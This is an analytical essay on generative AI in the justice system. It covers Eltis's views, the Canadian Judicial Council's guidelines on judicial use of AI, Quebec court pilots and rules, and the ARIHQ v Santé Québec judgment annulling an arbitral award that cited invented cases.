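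Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, also doubts that only companies will benefit. He expects cheap AI to help ordinary people recognise when they have a legal claim and file it, which he thinks will lead to a boom in litigation. The new claims would include abusive ones as well as good ones, and he does not think anyone can confidently predict the net effect.

Seyedin-Noor (2026), in *A flood at the courthouse door, part three*, predicts a surge in filings, as people without lawyers file complaints that look professional and people with lawyers file long-shot motions because they cost so little. Seyedin-Noor is a litigator who has seen how parties weigh such costs, but the article gives no figures. To test Eltis's claim, researchers would need to count debt and eviction filings before and after companies adopted AI, and check how many defendants responded.

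Arbel mainly fears how courts will respond if the boom comes. He argues that judges and legislatures have reacted to too many cases in the past by adjusting "legal thermostats", such as stricter procedures and higher standards of proof. People who finally get into court could then have weaker rights. He adds that courts might treat more disputes as too trivial to hear. For Eltis's purposes, that could be good or bad, since it would protect a tenant from a lawsuit over a tiny debt but might also stop her from suing for a small deposit.

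### Whether cheap help is better than none

An obvious objection to Eltis is that most poor people have no human lawyer for AI to replace. Bibas (2025), a US federal appeals judge, makes this argument in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*. He thinks AI is probably already better at legal work than most people who represent themselves, and that "some help is better than no help at all". He accepts that AI hallucinates and that rich firms will have better tools than the public. But he thinks lawyers have kept people from getting adequate help by insisting on full professional service at prices few can pay.

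Eltis compares a chatbot with a good lawyer, while Bibas compares it with having no legal help. According to Arbel, funding for legal aid in the United States rose from $1 billion in 2013 to $1.76 billion in 2022, adjusted for inflation, yet legal aid organisations still turn away 1.8 million people a year. For most of them, Bibas's comparison is the realistic one.

Eltis could answer that once a cheap substitute exists, governments may stop paying for human lawyers, leaving people who would have had one with a chatbot. She says that AI would reduce poor people's access to human justice, but she offers no evidence that governments have made such cuts. The worry is more persuasive where legal aid still reaches many people.

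Bibas and Eltis agree more than they first seem to, since both sort disputes by their nature. Bibas would keep human lawyers for serious crimes, and perhaps for divorce and child custody, because those clients need emotional support and moral advice. His argument is about help for litigants, so it doesn't support replacing the judge. A tenant could use a chatbot to prepare her defence and still have a person decide whether she keeps her home.

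Courts can also use AI to help human judges work faster. In Mehmood and colleagues' experiment, a district with median exposure to the assistant and targeted training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a 6.3 per cent increase over the average. The increase is modest compared with the 2.26 million cases pending in Pakistan's courts in 2024, but human judges still decided the cases.

### Small claims, debt and eviction

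In 2022 Eltis said that small claims were suitable for automation and that standardising them posed minimal danger, given enough oversight. In 2024 she singled out debt collection and rental disputes as areas where AI could do particular harm to vulnerable people. Many debt and rent cases are small claims, so she seems to have recommended automating some of the same kinds of cases she later warned about.

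The two positions are compatible if the difference is who uses the AI. In 2022 Eltis was discussing courts that use it to resolve disputes, and in 2024 she was discussing companies that use it to file claims. But a court can't choose one use without the other. If a landlord's software files the claim and the court's software decides it, there may be nobody checking whether the tenant owes the money.

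Eltis accepts that predictability may matter more than flexibility in contract law. Debt and rent cases are mostly contract cases, so her fear that algorithms will lock in existing precedent gives little reason to keep human judges for them, and her objection to automating them has to rest on inequality.

Inequality is also where the sorting test is weakest. Wealthy people are rarely sued over two months' rent, so a rule that sends rent disputes to software will mostly send poorer people there, even though wealth isn't one of its criteria. Eltis partly recognized this in 2022, when she said technology might not suit people who represent themselves and need guidance. But small claims courts are designed for people without lawyers, and some ban lawyers altogether, as Bibas notes, so her exception would cover most of the cases she thought were safe to leave to software.

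A better test would also depend on how much the losing side could lose and whether the parties disagree about the facts. Seyedin-Noor would let online platforms help people settle the smallest cases under human oversight, but when facts are disputed, would not let AI decide which of two credible people is telling the truth. Under this test, an undisputed traffic fine could stay automated, while Nadia would get a judge because she could lose her home and the landlord may deny that the heating was broken.

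Automating debt claims that nobody answers would still be a problem, even though they look like the easiest cases because there is no argument to weigh. A defendant may stay silent because she never understood the papers, and the judge may then be the only person left to notice that the debt is wrong.

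## Her advice to judges and how courts have used it

Eltis's practical advice is largely about keeping judges able and willing to catch such mistakes. She first outlined it in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, and two years later she co-wrote the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines.

### Buying and explaining court technology

In her 2022 interview with the Canadian Bar Association, Eltis said that courts like commercial platforms because they are ready to use and often free, but she warned that "there's no free lunch". She leaned towards courts developing some tools themselves. When her interviewer reminded her of Phoenix, the federal government's troubled payroll system, she conceded that a court would find it extremely difficult to build tools alone. She suggested that like-minded democracies develop them together over the long term. In the meantime, she said, courts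 could set conditions on the technology they buy.

She did not spell out the conditions, but her worries about data suggest that the supplier would have to store court records in Canada and not train its own models on them. A contract can secure both, but it can probably do less about updates that change how a tool behaves, because a single court is a small customer and the supplier updates the product for everyone.

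Her third proposal was about training. She did not want judges to leave anything technical to "the tech guy". She said a judge does not need to know how a tool works but should be able to explain to the people in a case how the judge is using it for them. Nadia's judge might tell her that a program had put the landlord's emails in date order and that the judge had then read them all. Any judge could meet this standard without the supplier's help, as long as the judge knows that the program uses AI.

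### The 2024 guidelines

The Council released an updated version of the guidelines by Felsky and Eltis in October 2026. The update is also meant to help judges deal with deepfakes, according to Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. Salyzyn (2026), in the legal ethics column *Summarize This?*, praised the Council's "ongoing thoughtful engagement" with the subject. The courts discussed below worked from the first edition.

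Alongside the ban on delegation, its preamble lets judges ask a law clerk legal questions and use clerical aids such as spell-checkers. Felsky and Eltis also call language models powerful tools for research, editing and translation. They do not say whether a judge may have a model summarise the evidence or draft the facts, though many of Eltis's own worries are about these uses.

The seven guidelines ask the following:

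1. Protect judicial independence. Judges should take part when a court plans, buys or sets up AI, because whoever chooses the training data influences the output. They should also watch what happens outside the courts, since a government that launched an AI platform to cut backlogs could take cases away from independent judges without meaning to.
2. Follow the courts' values and ethical rules. Judges should avoid introducing bias through AI, and should favour tools that people with disabilities can use.
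3. Obey the law. Chief justices and administrators should check that a tool complies with privacy, copyright and criminal law, and look into where its training data came from.
4. Keep information secure. Administrators should guard against leaks from sealed files and tampering with a model. Judges should recognise the risk of uploading a draft judgment to a free editing or translation site, and find out who can see the transcripts that video platforms make of confidential meetings.
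5. Use tools that can explain their output in terms that users and affected people can understand.
6. Track the effects. Before introducing AI, administrators should assess what it would do to independence, workload, backlogs, privacy, security, access to justice and the court's reputation. They should start with a pilot project and keep repeating the assessment.
7. Train people and support them. Nobody should use AI without first learning how to work with it.

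Chief justices and administrators are responsible for most of this work. An individual judge's main duties are to be careful with information, check AI output and get trained. Felsky and Eltis admit in a footnote that people may become unable to verify AI content as models evolve, which is awkward because much of their advice depends on people checking it.

Their boldest legal claim, made under the first guideline, is that Parliament cannot empower a state agency to oversee AI "by and before constitutionally independent courts" if the agency's officials come from neither the legislature nor the judiciary. Such an agency would presumably belong to the executive, and the government is often a party in court. If the agency could order a judge to stop using a tool, one of the litigants would have some control over how the court works.

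That seems right for an agency that supervises judges. But the word "before" also covers lawyers and litigants, and it is less clear why regulating their software would interfere with a court. Felsky and Eltis cite no decision for the claim. They also expect courts to obey privacy and criminal law, so they are objecting to who supervises the courts. Parliament could still pass general laws that courts must follow. One bill they mention, the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

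### Whether AI tools can explain themselves

Guideline 5 is hard to reconcile with Eltis's scholarship. Felsky and Eltis compare a tool's explanations to the reasons a judge must give, but in the French-language article she published the same year, Eltis doubted that demanding transparency helps, since a program matches patterns and has no reasons to disclose. If the article is right, generative AI cannot meet the guideline, and a court that took the guideline literally could not use generative AI for anything the guideline covers.

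The conflict is smaller if the guideline applies only to the systems it discusses, such as case management and dispute resolution. A scheduling program with fixed rules can report that it listed Nadia's case early because the eviction date was close. But the guideline covers "any AI tool used in court applications", so this narrow reading is generous.

Eltis's 2022 interview offers a better solution, because there she put the duty to explain on the judge. A judge can honestly say what they asked a tool to do, what they checked and why they accept the result, even if nobody can say why the model produced those particular words. This explanation would not reveal an influence the judge had failed to notice, but it gives the litigant something to contest and requires nothing that Eltis thinks is impossible.

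### Escott's practical objections

Escott thinks the concern about independence in the guidelines is hypothetical, and he also finds the guidelines hard to put into practice. He says they do not adequately distinguish generative AI from automated decision systems and other kinds, though each raises different problems. They tell courts to assess the impact of AI without saying how, and he suggests that courts use an existing method, such as UNESCO's or the federal government's. They also call for training without saying what it should contain. Since many courts have neither the money nor the expertise to work out these details themselves, he thinks the Council should have waited until courts had tried AI and learned what works.

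Waiting would have had a drawback, because some judges were already using AI, and Felsky and Eltis suspected that others were using it without realising. The Council also does not regulate the courts, so it could not have imposed a training course or an assessment form. But it could have recommended one, so Escott's criticism holds on that point.

His complaint about human oversight is weaker. He wants a firm "human in the loop" principle stating unequivocally that AI should not replace human judgment in judicial decisions. The preamble already bans delegation, and also uses the word "unequivocally". But it lacks any account of what a judge must do to remain the person who decides, so de-agency could set in without any judge openly breaking the ban.

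### Use in Canadian courts

In April 2026, *Canadian Lawyer* magazine asked 51 courts how they were dealing with generative AI, and 21 responded. Eleven, including the Supreme Court of Canada, said the Council's guidelines shaped their judges' approach (Mach 2026, *Canadian Lawyer survey*). Uptake was a little narrower than this figure suggests, because six of the eleven are in Nova Scotia, whose courts endorsed the guidelines on the advice of a single technology committee. Only three courts had rules for law clerks, who do much of the research that AI could take over.

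Courts that follow the guidelines have set very different policies. At the Quebec Court of Appeal, several judges tested legal AI software for some weeks, and their concerns led the court to bar judges, clerks and other staff from using it for now. The court also said its resources for evaluating and deploying AI were "more than limited", which supports Escott's point about money. Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal permanently adopted AI summaries of its decisions after a pilot in which the judge chairing each panel had to approve the summary. So the guidelines seem to rule out the extreme case and leave each court to decide the rest.

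The Superior Court of Québec has come closest to carrying out the Council's guidelines in full. Its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) lists them among the documents it takes into account. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 of the court's judges, about 11 per cent of the bench, tried nine AI assistants built with Microsoft software. The court required training beforehand and continuous assessment, as guidelines 6 and 7 recommend. It set up the assistants to refuse requests to draft judgments, interpret texts, summarise long documents or give legal opinions.

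The court also chose its tools much as Eltis had proposed in 2022, requiring the supplier to keep the data in Canada and not to train on what judges typed. But it still depended on others. The court told Mach that the tools' behaviour could change when the underlying provider updated its platform. It also had no AI expert of its own, because it relies on the provincial justice ministry for staffing decisions. These are small examples of the loss of control that Eltis worries about, though neither shows anyone influencing a case.

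Of the judges who answered the court's questionnaire, 84 per cent said that the tools were useful and did not compromise their autonomy or judgment. The court documented fewer than 10 hallucinations in 893 sessions. But the judges were volunteers reporting on themselves, and the court could document only the errors that someone noticed. The assistants also refused most of the tasks that could shape a judgment, so the pilot is better evidence about revising and translating text than about de-agency.

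### *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*

The Superior Court of Québec referred to Eltis's guidelines in its judgment of 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. The case concerned an arbitrator rather than a judge. Parties choose an arbitrator to settle a dispute privately.

A care home called Osman wanted about $1.2 million from a public health authority for the 23 months before its first resident arrived. Under their agreement, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had to give written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ did not give notice until August 2024. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

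The arbitrator supported this ruling with a legal article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the court decisions and the award did not exist. The reference numbers for the three decisions led to unrelated cases. A real decision with a number similar to the award's did involve a 30-day limit, but that limit came from the Labour Code, whereas the arbitrator had cited the award as approving one set by contract. His own reasoning cited no other legal authorities, and the genuine ones appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments.

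ARIHQ and Osman first argued that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a Quebec court cannot annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The Court of Appeal had also upheld a comparable notice requirement in a construction contract, so the arbitrator's result might have been correct.

Sheehan annulled the award on a different ground, article 646 of Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure, which applies when the arbitration did not follow the required procedure. In his view, arbitrators must do the reasoning themselves because parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision, deliberations must stay secret, and writing out reasons often reveals that a first impression was wrong. He concluded that this arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and given up control of the result. He found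 the breach serious enough to have probably affected the outcome and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

The judgment contains no direct evidence that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan inferred it from the invented authorities, on the balance of probabilities. The further inference that he delegated his decision is open to question, because an arbitrator could make up his own mind and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. Sheehan's point about writing reasons partly answers this objection, since someone who never looks up the cases skips work that might have changed his mind.

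The guidelines played a smaller part than the University of Ottawa suggests when it writes that Eltis's work helped to guide the court's analysis. Sheehan used them twice. He first quoted a statement by New York's judicial conduct commission against undue reliance on non-judges, noting that the Council's guidelines had cited it with approval. Later, after concluding from Quebec arbitration law and Supreme Court decisions that arbitrators must not delegate their decisions, he quoted the ban on delegation in the guidelines' preamble as further support.

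He also interpreted the second quotation more broadly than its wording supports. He introduced it by saying that the Council clearly prohibits judges from delegating the drafting of a decision to AI, but the passage forbids delegating the power to decide and does not mention drafting. Sheehan's wider reading may be sensible, since a judge who drafts nothing may end up deciding very little, but it goes beyond what Felsky and Eltis wrote.

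The health authority pointed to Federal Court cases that had upheld immigration decisions made with the help of software called Chinook. Sheehan replied that an officer had made the decision in each case. One of the cases was *Haghshenas*, which Felsky and Eltis cite as a challenge to a decision made with input from generative AI. That description seems to be wrong. In a statement that Sheehan quoted, the immigration department said Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and does not use AI for decision-making.

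Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* suggests that this is the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI. Sheehan did not ban the technology, and said that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor point. There is no report of an appeal.

The law firm BLG, in *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, reads the judgment as setting standards for judges too. The general principle that the person who hears a case must decide it does apply to judges. But litigants do not choose their judge, so Sheehan's argument from the parties' choice would not apply. The remedy could also differ. Sheehan noted that an appeal court, which looks for errors in the decision, might uphold a correct result despite a procedural breach. A judgment that relied on invented cases might therefore stand if its result were correct.

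### Quebec's stricter rules and fake evidence

That situation may already have arisen. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, raising the possibility that the judge had used AI. The episode made the province's courts see writing rules as urgent, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

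Four levels of Quebec court adopted those rules on 31 August, in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Their ban on delegation is much the same as the one in the Council's guidelines, which they do not cite. They are stricter about drafting, telling judges not to use generative AI for any part of their analysis or reasons, or even to correct the language of a draft judgment. They also state that generative AI cannot explain its own reasoning in the legal sense, and that the judge should be able to explain the result. This is close to Eltis's position in 2022, and it avoids the problem with Guideline 5.

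The Quebec rules allow a purely descriptive summary of testimony, but leave the judge to decide what is relevant. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because any summary leaves something out. An optional checklist is more useful against de-agency. Judges can use it to check whether they did their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis. Neither the Council's 2024 guidelines nor Escott's list of improvements includes anything as specific.

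A judge can easily look up a case to check that it exists, but may have nothing to compare a faked recording to. Eltis's CIFAR team is building an open-source detector of AI-generated evidence, and in 2026 it published a paper on a dataset for it. An open tool would fit her concern about proprietary systems. But if the detector gave a judge only a score, a litigant whose recording it flagged would need some way to contest the result.
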